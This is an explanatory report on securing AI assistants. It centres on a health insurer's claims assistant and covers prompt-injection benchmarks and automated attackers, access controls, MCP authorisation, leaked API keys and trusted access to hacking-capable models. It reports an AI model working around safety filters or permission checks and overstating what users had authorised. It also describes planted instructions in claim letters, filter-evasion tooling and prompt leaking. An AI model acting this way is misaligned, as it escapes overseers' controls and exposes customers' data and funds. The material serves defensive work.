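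Models do accept claims of authorisation that they cannot verify. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the September test report for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, covers two models with the same weights but different safeguards. Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims somewhat more readily than the earlier Claude Opus 5. Anthropic also monitored its own staff's use of the new model and found that, in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, it worked around safety filters or broken permission checks to finish the user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Even at that rate, an insurer would not want an assistant to assume that a supervisor had given approval.

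*Agents of Chaos*, a collection of eleven case studies in which researchers stress-tested agents, includes agents that gave away access by complying with people who were not their owners. Access control has to hold even when the model is wrong about whom to obey. If the insurer writes a payment limit only in the system prompt, a persuasive letter or handler may get past it.

### Filters on the way in and out

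A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that examines the main model's inputs or outputs. Developers use filters to defend against attackers, who may be users asking for help with something harmful or outsiders who have planted instructions in material the model will read.

OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests, and also uses filters around the model and detection afterwards. In its tests of disguised requests for help with hacking, the model Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The filters and detection would still need to catch the remaining requests, roughly one in twelve.

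Anthropic guards against planted instructions with what it calls prompt injection probes, which inspect the results a tool returns before the model acts on them. Some of its agents have a mode that adds a second filter to block actions that look dangerous, so an attack has to get past both checks. Anthropic runs the probes across many of its own products, but an insurer that writes its own application would need to confirm whether it gets the same protection.

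Filters share some of the model's weakness because they also have to judge meaning. A list of forbidden phrases is easy to evade, since an attacker can word the same command in many ways. A stricter filter catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work, and Anthropic accepts that its filters for hacking and biology block some harmless requests. At the insurer, a filter might block a toxicology report. It would have no basis for blocking a handler's polite request for a neighbour's medical file, because nothing in the request shows that the handler is not assigned to that claim.

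### What the tests measure

Developers now publish how often prompt injection succeeds, and the rates depend heavily on how the attack reaches the model. A direct attack comes through the user's own messages, while an indirect one comes through outside content, such as a claim letter. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct injections but 97.13% of indirect ones, so the indirect attacks succeeded nearly 300 times as often. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reported the same pattern for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from OpenAI's automated attacker and at higher rates when attacks came through tools and outside content.

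The largest outside test is a public contest run by Gray Swan, a security company, with the UK and US governments' AI institutes and several of the developers whose models are under attack. Contestants try to plant instructions that make an agent do something irreversible, such as leaking private data or sending money. Dziemian and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and 8,648 attempts (about 3%) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, so developers cannot count on general gains in capability to solve the problem.

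Gray Swan has held rounds of the contest as recently as August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and it turns the best attacks into a benchmark. Anthropic's September results cover 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1 with one attempt and 1.0% with 15, compared with 0.4% and 4.8% against Opus 5. In the scenarios where the agent used software tools, which most resemble the claims assistant, the rate for Fable 5.1 was 0.0% even after 15 attempts. The best model from another company failed 9.2% of the time after 15 attempts, and most of the others failed between 24% and 53% of the time. Gray Swan tested those models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards.

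Anthropic warns that a fixed set of attacks can give a false sense of security because real attackers invent new ones, so it also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its attempts. Shade trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, and Gray Swan then ran it against newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each scenario. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success. All three models used extended reasoning.

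| Model | Original Shade | Original Shade, with probes | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18 of 40) | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 0.39% (11 of 40) | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7 of 40) | 0.09% (5 of 40) | 19.47% (36 of 40) | 15.76% (35 of 40) |

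Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 against the original Shade because of Anthropic's filter for hacking requests. When this filter flags a request, it sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In this test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that got a valid response, and it followed the planted instructions 9.77% of the time. None of the attacks succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The hacking filter therefore made the system more vulnerable to planted instructions, and Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

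Attacks succeeded much less often in other tests. When agents operated a computer through its screen, Shade succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 2 of 2,800 attempts. Anthropic's own test of agents in a web browser included ten attempts in each of 110 environments. Attacks succeeded 29 times without safeguards and never with both filters on.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* benchmark uses longer office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company sells protection against such attacks, so its results call for some caution, but the benchmark's tasks are closer to an insurer's work than coding is.

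### How a 1% risk becomes 87%

An attack that rarely succeeds on a single attempt can still be likely to succeed over many. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next. The chance that 200 attempts all fail is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, so the attacker has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. For *n* attempts, each with a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

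The 87% figure depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose 100 insurers use the same model in different ways, and every attack works at one of them but none works at the other 99. The average success rate is still 1%, but 200 attempts against a randomly chosen insurer have only a 1% chance of success, because repeating an attack doesn't help at an insurer where no attack works.

The published results fall between these extremes. If attempts were independent, the original Shade, at 2.68% per attempt, would have a better than 99% chance of breaking each scenario for Opus 5 within 200 attempts, and so would break practically all 40. It broke 27. VentureBeat reported a similar pattern for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, where attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th when the model operated a computer through its screen. If those attempts were independent,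 the attacker would have passed 78.6% within the first ten. Some set-ups are evidently much harder to break than others, and an insurer cannot tell from an average success rate which kind it has.

Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt, and one who finds an attack that works can reuse it. Anthropic gives the example of a single malicious email, sent to a thousand inboxes, that compromises every agent that reads it and falls for it.

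A claimant would have trouble making 200 attempts on the insurer directly, because each letter takes time and a failed attempt may make staff suspicious. Anthropic makes a similar point about its own tests, which let the attacker practise on the target and try again without being caught. But a claimant could rent the same model, build an imitation of the claims assistant and practise on that. The imitation would not need to be perfect, since attacks that Shade learned on earlier Claude models still worked on later ones.

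### Will better training close the gap?

There is good evidence that developers can make models much harder to manipulate. Between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the benchmark's attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 6.5% to 1.0%. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Even the stronger Shade had no success with the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, and all its successes came from requests that the filter had passed to the older model. On this view, developers are steadily training out models' vulnerability to prompt injection. The insurer may reasonably expect next year's model to ignore nearly every planted command, and can accept the remaining risk as it already does with employees, who are sometimes fooled by forged letters.

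A low attack success rate depends on the attacker as well as the model. In the same 40 scenarios, against the same model, Opus 5, the original Shade succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and the stronger version in 90.93%. Anthropic regards the stronger version as a stress test because it had practised on the scenarios used in the test, so the insurer should not expect attacks to succeed nine times out of ten. But the insurer also could not have predicted from the 2.68% rate how well the model would resist a better attacker.

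Fable 5.1's perfect score also needs careful interpretation, because the 2,826 requests were those the hacking filter had let through, and they may have contained easier attacks than the rest. Even if the requests were typical and independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker with 200 attempts would have a nearly one in five chance of succeeding at least once.

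How much this matters depends on the harm a successful attack could do. If the assistant only summarises letters, a rare failure produces a bad summary that a handler may notice. If it can send money, a persistent attacker needs to succeed only once. David C advises against using a language model at all if the system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Better training makes the assistant safer to use, but the insurer should not rely on training alone to protect the payment system from a malicious claimant.

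### Telling customers what is still broken

Since the developer cannot remove every weakness, it has to explain the ones it knows about. ETSI recommends that the developer's documentation cover the model's intended uses and limits, its guardrails, the sources of its training data and the ways it is likely to fail. A deployer that knows a model sometimes follows commands in documents it reads can then avoid connecting it to the payment tool.

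Some developers have been reluctant to take responsibility for these weaknesses. In Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, a security company describes reporting flaws in several AI tools to the companies that made them. Almost all replied that the flaws were not their problem, and considered prompt injection outside the scope of their security programmes. This account comes from one company and names no vendors. But a developer that will not take reports about a weakness is also unlikely to document it well.

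Even detailed documentation has limits. Anthropic's card runs to more than 200 pages and includes tests of coding agents and web browsers, but an insurer won't find a test of a claims assistant with 400 users. Published figures can also be wrong. Gray Swan discovered that some results in Anthropic's earlier cards came from models using extended reasoning when it was supposed to be switched off. ETSI requires deployers to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use, and to justify in writing any choice of a poorly documented model.

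### What the developer cannot know

The developer gives all of this information to the insurer, but the insurer holds most of the knowledge that access decisions depend on. The developer doesn't know that one handler works on dental claims and another investigates fraud, or that a third isn't allowed to open a relative's file. The insurer is what ETSI calls the data custodian for the claim files.

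Single sign-on passes a little of this information to the developer. If the insurer sent all of it, the copy of its staff list and file permissions would go out of date whenever someone changed teams, and would show another company where the sensitive files are. The developer would also have no way to check the copy, so if a manager at the insurer listed the wrong person as a fraud investigator, the developer would give that person an investigator's access.

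Suppose a claims handler resigns on a Friday and nobody closes the account. On Monday the former handler logs in from home with the right password and asks the model for a summary of a claim. The request contains no hidden commands, and it looks the same to the developer as the hundreds the handler sent while employed.

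## What can only the deployer secure?

The insurer could have stopped the former handler's Monday request by closing the account on Friday. It has to enforce most of its access decisions, including this one, in its own systems, before a request reaches the model and after the answer comes back.

### One request, from sign-in to log

Suppose a dental handler asks the assistant to check whether a policy covers a crown and, if it does, to draft a €600 payment. The handler has already signed in through the insurer's identity system, which checked a password and a code from the handler's phone, then passed the handler's staff number to the application. Without this sign-in, anyone who found the application's address could use it. If the system required only a password, anyone who tricked a handler into revealing one could also get in.

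Administrators can change the system prompt for all 400 people, so they need stronger protection than handlers. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), a guide from US and allied security agencies, recommends that administrators use more than one proof of identity and work from dedicated computers.

The application then checks what this handler may do. The simplest method is to give each person a role, such as "dental handler" or "supervisor", with a fixed set of permissions. The guide recommends rules based on attributes instead, where an organisation can manage them. These rules could also cover which handler is working on the claim and whether the claimant is a relative. If the application skips this check, a trainee has the same powers as a supervisor. The check also has to run on the insurer's server, because if the application only hides the payment button from trainees, a trainee who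 can send the same request without the button can still make payments.

Next, the request goes to a gateway, a program on the insurer's servers that holds the API key for the model. The gateway adds the key and forwards the request to the host. The handler never sees the key, and malicious software on the handler's laptop can't find it there. The gateway can also count requests per handler, which the host can't do because it sees the insurer as a single customer.

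Some application builders put the key in the app itself, which gives a copy to everyone who installs it. CyberInsider's *Hundreds of iPhone apps found leaking OpenAI Gemini credentials* describes a study in which researchers looked for exposed keys by intercepting the traffic of 444 iPhone apps with AI features. Builders also need to keep keys out of the text the model reads. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) lists where a key can end up once it enters a model's input, including the saved conversation, records of tool use, messages to other agents and the answers that users see. The paper evaluates a design in which a vault outside the model holds the keys and uses them to carry out the model's requests.

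The assistant's search for the policy and the dentist's invoice returns only files that this handler is allowed to open. If the search ignores the handler's permissions, the assistant could use any claim in the archive in its answer.

The model then writes its answer and proposes a payment. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate computers, distinguishes the action a model selects from the permission the system exercises. The insurer maintains this distinction by treating the proposal as a request that still needs approval. If the application carries out whatever the model proposes, the model in effect decides what the handler may do.

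The payment system itself looks up the handler's limit, compares the bank account with the one on record, and asks the handler to confirm. The confirmation screen should take the amount and payee from the draft payment. If it shows the model's summary instead, a model that has followed a planted instruction could describe a payment to a stranger as €600 to the dentist, and the handler would approve it.

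### What to log, and what to leave out

Each of these systems should log what it did under the same request number, so that an investigator can connect the handler, the files that the search returned, the model's proposal and the payment. The host's log isn't enough for this because it records only that the insurer's key sent a request. Without its own logs, the insurer might discover a bad payment but not whether a handler, a stolen login or a claimant's letter had caused it.

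The deployer also has to review the logs. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* recommends alerts for unusual behaviour, including very frequent or repetitive inputs. Alerts can catch misuse that permission checks allow. For example, if a handler who normally opens 40 claims a day opens 900, an alert can flag the increase even if the handler had permission to open every claim.

Logs can also leak credentials. Programmers often make a program print details of what it is doing to help them find faults. Agent software may feed that output back into the model's input, including any key it contains. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, examined 17,022 add-ons for agents, sampled from 170,226 on a public marketplace. Debugging messages of this kind accounted for 73.5% of the credential-leaking flaws they found. The insurer should log a name or number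 that identifies the key the gateway used, never the key itself.

### An instruction is not a permission

The insurer could try to keep claims confidential by giving the assistant the whole archive and adding a line to the system prompt that forbids it to reveal other customers' files. The confidential text would then be in the model's input whenever it answers. The model will usually comply, but the rule can fail in the same ways as a payment limit in the system prompt. The model may also leak a fact without quoting the file. For example, it might refuse to show a psychiatric report but mention the diagnosis while explaining why a dental claim needs review.

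Only the filter enforces a permission, because the model can't reveal a psychiatric report that the search never returns. The handler can claim to be a supervisor or invent an emergency, but neither changes what the search returns, because the search takes the handler's identity from the sign-in, not the conversation.

There is some evidence on how well instructions work, although it concerns system prompts rather than customer files. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) reports that more than 80% of the applications tested, across several platforms, revealed their system prompts. About 52% of those that leaked had an instruction against it in the prompt. Such instructions may have protected some of the applications that did not leak. But if 80 out of 100 applications leaked, about 42 of them did so despite an instruction. Even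 if all 20 of the others had one, the instruction failed in 42 of 62 cases, or about two-thirds. If fewer of the 20 had one, the failure rate was higher.

In 1.6% of cases the leak also exposed access secrets, such as API keys, that should never have been in the prompt. A popular travel-planning application had put its key for a mapping service in the system prompt, where anyone who extracted the prompt could take it.

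A permission filter should run before the search ranks its results. To make documents searchable for a language model, an indexing program usually splits each one into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that the search can find passages close in meaning to a question. The program should also attach the claim number to every passage. When a handler asks a question, the search can then look up which claims the handler may open, discard passages from all the others, and rank what remains. If it instead ranks the whole archive, keeps the ten best passages and then removes the forbidden ones, the handler may get nothing even when a permitted file contains the answer.

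Permissions also change after indexing. If the index has its own copy of the access list and updates it every midnight, a handler who leaves the fraud team at noon can still search fraud files for another twelve hours. Checking the current permissions at each request prevents this but slows searches somewhat.

Data can also reach users through copies that the search filter does not cover. If an application saves answers and reuses them for similar questions, a dental handler could receive an answer written for a psychiatric handler. Retraining the model on old claims creates a harder problem, because everyone uses the same weights and a search filter cannot withhold what the model has memorised.

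The filter can only be as strict as the archive's permissions. If the archive lets all 400 handlers open every claim, the assistant will search every claim no matter which handler is asking. Such broad access may have done little harm when a handler had to know which file to look for, but it matters more once a handler can ask a question about all the files at once.

### Whose authority the agent uses

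A delegated token avoids the problems of both borrowing a handler's login and using a service account with access to every claim. A token is a digital pass that a program presents with its request. The insurer's identity system can issue one that names both the handler and the assistant, permits only a few actions on one service, and expires after perhaps ten minutes.

The assistant should then have only the permissions that it and the handler share. Suppose the handler may read dental claims, draft payments up to €1,000 and change customers' bank details. The assistant may read any claim and draft payments, but the insurer never lets it change bank details. While it works for this handler, the assistant can read dental claims and draft payments up to €1,000, but it can't change bank details or open the psychiatric claims that it can read for other handlers.

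Some jobs run without a user. If the assistant sorts incoming letters overnight, it needs its own account, with only the permissions that sorting requires. The account might let the assistant read the day's post and attach labels, but not access payments or old claims.

Short lifetimes protect tokens just as expiry dates protect API keys. If each token works for only one service, a token stolen from the archive can't be used in the payment system. NIST (2026) finalised guidelines in September to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers.

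Delegated tokens also limit the damage when a planted instruction in a claimant's letter turns the assistant into a confused deputy, as David C warned. An assistant using the broad service account could reach the whole archive. With a delegated token, it could reach only the files the handler is allowed to open, though these may still include thousands of dental claims. If the insurer narrows the token further, to the one claim on the handler's screen, the letter could expose little beyond the file it arrived in. The handler could then no longer ask how colleagues had settled similar claims, so the insurer might offer that as a separate function without a payment tool.

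### The Model Context Protocol's rules

Many applications connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from November 2024. An MCP server offers a tool or a data source, such as the claims archive, and an MCP client is the part of the application that calls the server. The current authorisation rules come from the 28 July 2026 revision, which WorkOS (2026), a login software company, still described as current in September.

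Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional, so an archive server can comply with the protocol and still answer anyone who reaches it. Its authorisation rules cover connections over the web, while a tool that runs on the same computer as the client should get its credentials from that computer's settings.

If the insurer does use authorisation, the client first sends a request without a token. The archive server rejects it and indicates where to get a token and which permissions, or scopes, the request needs. The client then sends the handler's browser to an authorisation server, which issues tokens and could be part of the insurer's existing identity system. Once the handler approves the access, the client receives a token and attaches it to every later request.

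Each token is for one server. The client must name that server when it asks for the token, and the server must reject tokens meant for any other. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids servers from passing on tokens they receive. If the archive server needs data from a hospital's billing service, it has to get a separate token for that service. The protocol recommends short-lived tokens but doesn't require them.

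The rules also address a confused deputy problem that can arise without a language model. Some MCP servers connect their clients to another company's service and use one fixed identity there for all of them. An attacker who registers a new client might then benefit from consent that a user gave for a different client. The server must therefore ask the user to approve each newly registered client.

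Agents often find out partway through a task that they need more access. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, explains that tasks may run for a long time across several systems and need extra privileges as new information arrives. If the assistant has permission to read files and tries to change one, the server should refuse and name the missing permission. The client can then request a new token, and it should include its earlier permissions in the request along with the new one. Nothing in this exchange removes a permission that the agent no longer needs, so the insurer has to do that itself, for instance by revoking all of the assistant's tokens when the handler closes the claim.

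A scope such as "files:read" doesn't identify which files, and this is the insurer's largest gap. AuthZed, which sells permissions software, argues that current MCP implementations leave a gap between checking a token and controlling access to a particular record. The company profits from filling that gap, but the Agentic AI Foundation describes the same division of work, in which the authorisation server issues the token and the tool's server checks it and then applies its own local policy. At the insurer, that policy lists which handlers may open which claims, and no protocol can supply it.

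### NIST's work on agent identity

US government guidance on agent identity is still at an early stage. The concept paper that Booth and colleagues published in February received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference talk scheduled for November. NIST has published a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub, and it now takes feedback on a rolling basis. It plans a project to demonstrate how agents can identify themselves and obtain permissions, but has not yet published a draft description. NIST staff have also begun a series of blog posts, the second of which is *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

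Booth and colleagues want to build on existing standards, including OAuth, which MCP uses for authorisation, and SCIM, which automates the creation and removal of accounts. The project would eventually produce a practice guide with working examples from NIST's laboratory. It would concentrate on agents inside companies, which suits the insurer, but it excludes retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents for a model to answer from. The guide may therefore help the insurer control how the assistant uses the payment system, but leave the insurer to work out how to filter the claims archive.

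### How many keys leak

These permissions do little to stop a thief who has a working credential. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding such leaks, scans public code on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, for strings in the format of a key or password. When a format is easy to confuse with harmless text, the company counts a string only if the credential was valid when it first appeared.

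Owners have since cancelled some of the keys in the total, so a thief could not use all of them today. "AI services" includes search and workflow tools that programmers connect to models, as well as the models themselves. GitGuardian added many detectors for AI services during the year, so part of the increase may reflect better detection, although the company recalculates older figures to keep the years comparable.

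Counts of working keys are much smaller. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. It partly blames popular set-up guides, which show users how to put keys directly into those files. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched the code that about 10 million websites send to visitors' browsers, and tested the keys they found with harmless requests to the companies that had issued them. Of 1,037 strings that looked like OpenAI keys, 181 worked. The owners of the others had already revoked or replaced them. The study covered only landing pages and 14 services, so the true number of exposed keys is higher.

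Once exposed, a key can remain usable for years. Demir and colleagues found that credentials across all 14 services had been publicly exposed for an average of 12 months. About half of the credentials disappeared within two weeks after the researchers notified the owners, which suggests that many owners hadn't known about the exposure. But when GitGuardian retested keys that had worked in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Owners may hesitate to cancel a key because they have copied it into many programs and don't know which ones will break. The insurer's gateway helps because it keeps the key in one place.

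Keeping code private is not enough to protect keys. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of companies' internal code repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. It also found that 28% of incidents happened entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira, where staff paste keys while trying to fix something.

The host sometimes creates the exposure. Google had issued keys that websites put in their public code, because the keys only identified a project for billing. If somebody then enabled Google's Gemini models in that project, the same keys gave access to the models. ThaiCERT's *Thousands of Publicly Exposed Google Cloud API Keys Risk Unauthorized Access* (2026) reports that the security company Truffle Security found nearly 2,900 such keys, and that Google had not explicitly warned customers. A customer who used the keys as Google originally intended could still have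 exposed uploaded files and paid for a stranger's requests.

### The stolen Azure OpenAI keys

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service hosts OpenAI's models for business customers. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that people were using customers' API keys to generate prohibited images, and after investigating, it concluded that the keys were stolen. It sued ten unidentified people that December and obtained a court order to seize a website central to the operation. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

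Microsoft alleges that the group stole keys from several customers and built a service around them. Users typed a description of a picture into a program called de3u. The program sent it to a proxy server, which forwarded it to Azure with a stolen key, so Azure treated the request as a customer's. The software also tried to stop Azure from rewriting prompts and reported the prompts that the filters rejected, which helped the group learn to get around the filters. According to the complaint, the defendants generated thousands of harmful images. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) adds that members of the group resold access and users made sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

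The announcement attributes the thefts to credentials that the group scraped from public sources. The complaint alleges systematic theft but states that Microsoft doesn't know exactly how the defendants got all of the keys.

A customer that had left its key in public code could have found it with a scanner before the thieves did. It could also have had its programs sign in to Azure with tokens from Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, instead of keys. Microsoft advises customers to do this for production work, or else to monitor who has their keys and replace them regularly. The customer's own records gave it the best chance of noticing a theft. If a company's gateway had logged 10,000 requests in a month and Microsoft billed it for 60,000, somebody else was probably using its key. A charge for generating images would be an even clearer sign if the company used the service only to summarise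 documents.

Unlike any single customer, Microsoft could compare traffic across accounts and notice, for example, if requests made with several customers' keys started arriving in the same unusual format. It also runs abuse monitoring, which looks for harmful content and suspicious patterns of use. But content monitoring can miss a thief who follows the content rules. Microsoft reports that three of the unidentified users gained access but did not appear to generate anything it prohibited.

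Microsoft also made keys the default for most Azure services, so a customer who never read the advice got the weaker option. A host can change a default for all new customers at once. It can also search public places for its own keys, and Demir and colleagues note that Azure and Google Cloud respond to public exposures by disabling keys or notifying their owners. Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys* describes a scanner that automatically reports exposed keys to Google, OpenAI and Stripe, though its makers say other large issuers make this harder. But scanning public pages does not help with keys stolen from private systems.

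### Deployers without security staff

An insurance broker with six employees might object that all of this assumes a much bigger company. It has nobody to build a gateway or maintain a permission filter, and its owner will not read logs every morning. A rule that requires these things may lead the broker to sign a policy document without changing its security.

The objection is fair, and more training would only partly answer it, because experts leak keys too. ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* reports that the security company Wiz checked leading AI companies and found leaked keys, some of which gave access to information about the companies' own members. If such companies make these mistakes, a six-person broker needs a product that takes little effort to use safely.

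A supplier can do most of the technical work. It can link the assistant to the broker's existing email accounts, keep the model key on its own servers, and build the permission filter, payment check and logs into the product. Newer standards should make some of this easier. Raj (2026), in *MCP Server Authentication in 2026*, describes a June addition to MCP that lets a company's identity system grant access to approved tools centrally.

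| Step | What the supplier can do | What the broker still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Require a second proof of identity from the first day | Close accounts when people leave |
| Roles | Start every user with few permissions | Decide who needs more |
| Model key | Store it, replace it and watch for misuse | Nothing, unless it has keys of its own |
| Search | Apply the permissions on each file | Set those permissions correctly |
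| Payments | Require a separate approval | Set the limits and check the payee |
| Logs | Record events and send alerts | Judge whether unusual activity was legitimate |

The broker's tasks mostly require knowledge of its own business, which the owner of a six-person firm already has. The owner knows when somebody leaves but may forget to close the account. A supplier can send a monthly list of active accounts as a reminder, but it can't tell who should no longer have one. It could also close accounts after a month without use, but that would not stop someone who logs in the Monday after resigning.

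Relying on a supplier also creates a shared point of failure. GitGuardian's researchers found a flaw in Smithery.ai, a popular registry that hosts MCP servers. The flaw exposed more than 3,000 servers and the keys of thousands of customers. A broker that leaves its keys with a supplier is less likely to lose them through its own mistake, but a flaw at the supplier may expose them along with other customers' keys. The broker can reduce the damage by giving the supplier's software access only to the files the assistant needs.

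If nobody at the broker can take on even the tasks in the right-hand column, the firm can choose an assistant that has less access. Staff could paste in the text they want summarised, so the assistant would need no connection to the client files or the bank account. The supplier would still receive whatever they pasted, but someone who stole a login couldn't use the assistant to search the rest of the files.

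## Should developers choose who may use their most capable models?

Closing old accounts, guarding keys and filtering every search can protect a deployer like the health insurer from thieves, careless staff and dishonest claimants, but these controls don't stop a deployer from using a model to break into other people's computers. A developer can try to prevent that by vetting its customers.

Vetting matters most for models that are good at hacking. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release. In testing, the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it one evening to look for flaws, and by morning they had working exploits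 (code that uses a flaw to break in).

A developer could make its model refuse all such work, but defenders need it too. A bank's security team may want an exploit to check that a flaw is real or that a patch has fixed it, and a thief could send an identical request. Anthropic therefore releases the same model as both Fable and Mythos. Anyone can use Fable, whose safeguards block or limit risky work, but only vetted organisations can use Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A scheme that offers a capability only to customers the developer has vetted is called a trusted access programme.

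### How the programmes work

Anthropic first offered Mythos through Project Glasswing. Its *Claude Project Glasswing* names twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Anthropic itself, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people.

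Other security teams can now apply through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers. A "red team" attacks an organisation's systems with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks and writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
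| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Applicants must prove their identity with a passport or similar photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Companies also give their registration number. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* names Persona Identities as the firm that runs these checks. Applicants also describe their security work, and those seeking the higher tiers must provide evidence of it, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report.

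They must also vouch for their own access controls. For Defense Access, Anthropic requires a second proof of identity at sign-in and new API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December it will no longer accept long-lived keys. Red Team Access also requires background checks and company-controlled devices. These requirements exist because a vetted account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one.

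Anthropic still prohibits approved customers in every tier from some activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system until it stops working. It keeps customers' data to look for misuse, for 30 days by default with Mythos models, although some customers have exemptions. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. The host can also affect who gets access. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet let people review automated safety alerts, so only customers with an exemption from data retention can join the programme through Bedrock.

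OpenAI runs a similar programme, Daybreak, which began as Trusted Access for Cyber. Its Blue tier makes some general models less likely to refuse defensive work. The Red tier, open only to organisations, adds specialised hacking models and covers authorised attacks. The newest of these models, GPT-6 Cyber, needs further approval. Individuals must have a physical security key. Even after approval, the extra capability stays off until someone turns it on, which is a sensible secure default. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that these checks will not prevent all misuse and says they work alongside the company's other safeguards.

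### Three levels of restriction

A 2025 proposal called "differential access" gives developers a method for deciding how much to restrict access. According to the proposal, developers usually consider the harm that a capability could do but often don't ask whether important defenders could use it safely. If developers then refuse everyone, defenders go without a capability that attackers may steal, build for themselves or find in an open-weight model. The proposal is therefore designed to give defenders an advantage, and even its strictest approach gives some of them access.

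The most open approach is to *promote access*. A developer releases a low-risk capability widely, perhaps as an open-weight model, and encourages defenders to adopt it by offering early access or financial help. For a medium-risk capability, the developer would *manage access* by checking users' identities, setting detailed permissions and giving priority to defenders whose work protects others, such as software suppliers. For the most dangerous capabilities, such as those that would give a user the hacking power of a state, it would *deny by default*, admit only a few selected users and monitor them continuously.

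The choice depends on the model's capabilities, the developer's goals and the defenders in question. The proposal's criteria are how securely a defender could use the model and how much other people depend on that defender. These criteria can conflict, because a small water company may supply a whole town but have nobody who could use a hacking model safely. Under one of the proposed schemes, the model's owner could carry out simulated attacks for such organisations, showing them their weaknesses without giving them access to the model.

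Anthropic and OpenAI now combine all three approaches. Anyone can use their public models to review code, the Defense and Blue tiers manage access, and Specialized Access is close to denial by default. But the proposal lists considerations and sets no fixed thresholds, so two developers could follow it faithfully and admit different customers.

### The Mythos Preview breach

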